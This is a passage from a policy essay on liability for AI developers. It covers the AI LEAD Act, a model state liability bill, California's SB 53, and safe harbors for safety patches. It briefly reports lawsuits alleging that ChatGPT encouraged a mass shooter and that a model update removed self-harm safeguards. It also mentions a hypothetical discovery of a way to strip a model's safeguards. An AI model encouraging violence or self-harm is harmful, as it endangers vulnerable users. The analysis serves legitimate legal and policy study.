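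Regulators can also attach conditions to the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to the buyer. The court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8, 2026.

### The bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is one. Injured people could sue developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer, meaning a business that uses or offers the system, could be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system.

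The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 for states to adopt, covers updates in more detail. It would apply to general-purpose models capable of causing serious harm and would treat them as products even when a developer supplies them as a service. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider, among other things:

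- whether the developer monitored the model after release and had ways to investigate problems promptly and reduce them, update the model or withdraw it;
- whether the developer tested the model again after "material capability enhancement, fine-tuning, or change in deployment configuration".

The item on monitoring makes doing nothing riskier for a developer. It would also help a developer that kept a good repair process and still missed a fault. The item on testing is harder to interpret, because "material" may apply only to the first kind of change or to all of them. If it applies only to the first, even a small retraining to improve answers about self-harm would require new tests, and an edit to the system prompt might too. The testing only has to be "reasonable", so a court could accept an hour of checks for an urgent edit, but a cautious lawyer might ask for more.

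A developer can escape liability under the bill if it proves that a third party substantially altered the model and caused the harm. The developer's own updates never count, which makes sense because a company could otherwise escape liability for a model by changing it. The exception also excludes ordinary fine-tuning by others and any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. A developer that publishes a model's weights would therefore often remain liable for what people did with them, which weakens the legal incentive that Ramakrishnan sees for publishing.

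One detail could favor leaving a model unchanged: the third party's change must have been unforeseeable at the time of the model's release "or last update". Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, and in 2028 researchers discover an unexpected way to strip its safeguards. If the developer patches an unrelated fault in 2029, a court may ask what the developer could foresee in 2029. Without the patch, the date would stay at 2027. Few developers would leave a dangerous fault in place for this advantage, but legislators could remove the advantage by judging foreseeability at the date of the third party's change.

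Other parts of the bill discourage developers from freezing their models. The bill would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, however old the model is, so an unchanged model would gain no exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If they couldn't produce them, a court could assume the missing records were unfavorable to them. This gives developers a reason to test their models, because those that never did would have no results to show. However, the bill doesn't restrict the use of later fixes as evidence, and it doesn't require developers to carry insurance. If a developer went bankrupt, victims might still collect from other companies that helped cause the harm, because the bill would make those companies jointly liable.

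California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It doesn't create claims for injured people. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses. The largest developers must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

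This is a mild burden. A developer can publish the report with the update, needs nobody's approval and has some say in how large an update must be to require a report. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its risk assessments cover disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A patch to a chatbot's answers about self-harm would rarely be large enough to trigger a report.

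### What developers have argued

In July 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, Anthropic asked legislators to regulate less in advance and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. It suggested that courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether the company had been careful. Anthropic worried that fixed rules would fall behind the technology, which is an argument against approval rules more than against liability. It argued for its position without data on how companies respond to liability.

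A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. This defense doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had changed the model, but it is easier for a company to maintain if it monitors less. That is a reason to make monitoring count in a developer's favor, as the model bill does.

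### Protecting good-faith fixes

The simplest proposal is a stronger evidence rule. A state could bar plaintiffs from using any later safety update to prove a defect, including in strict liability claims, and could extend the protection to fixes made before the injury, as Richardson wanted. The objection is that this would exclude useful evidence, such as the patch that Ben, the user hurt by an old snapshot, needs for his case.

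*Raine* suggests that such a rule would also leave developers exposed. The most damaging material in the complaint includes OpenAI's statement about long conversations and its scores for GPT-4o, and neither is a fix. To protect that kind of material, a legislature would have to cover a company's investigation as well. Congress did something similar for hospitals in 2005, when it made certain reports to patient safety organizations confidential and kept them out of most lawsuits. If AI developers had the same protection, they could include embarrassing test results in the confidential reports, and families like the Raines might never learn what a developer knew. One compromise would protect the analysis a company does after finding a problem but not the original logs and test scores.

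A safe harbor for tested patches would lower *b* instead. A developer that tested a safety update properly, released it in stages and watched for problems would owe nothing for side effects that it couldn't reasonably have caught. Such a developer would often win a negligence case anyway, so the safe harbor would matter most under strict liability.

*Raine* illustrates two problems with a safe harbor for safety updates. First, if the developer's label were enough, any change might qualify. OpenAI could have called its 2024 guidance on self-harm a safety update, while the Raines say the same change removed a safeguard. Second, GPT-4o scored perfectly on single questions but much worse in longer conversations, so a safe harbor based on the single-question test would have protected a model that failed in the way people actually used it. Legislators could require tests that resemble real use,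 and an outside body to update them, but each requirement would slow an urgent fix.

The safe harbor should also end when the developer learns that the patch is doing harm. Otherwise a developer could release a tested filter, discover that it abruptly cuts off people in crisis, and keep the safe harbor's protection by leaving the filter unchanged.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, as introduced in June 2025, would have shielded developers from many claims over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. In return, developers would have had to publish documentation on each model and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the model fails. This would reward a developer for disclosing a fault, whereas ordinary liability may punish it for doing so. But the deadline applied only to the documentation, so a developer could publish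 the fault, keep its immunity and leave the model unchanged. The professional using it would then have to work around the fault or take the blame. A duty to fix serious faults within a reasonable time would close that gap, though courts would have to decide which faults were serious and how long a careful repair should take.
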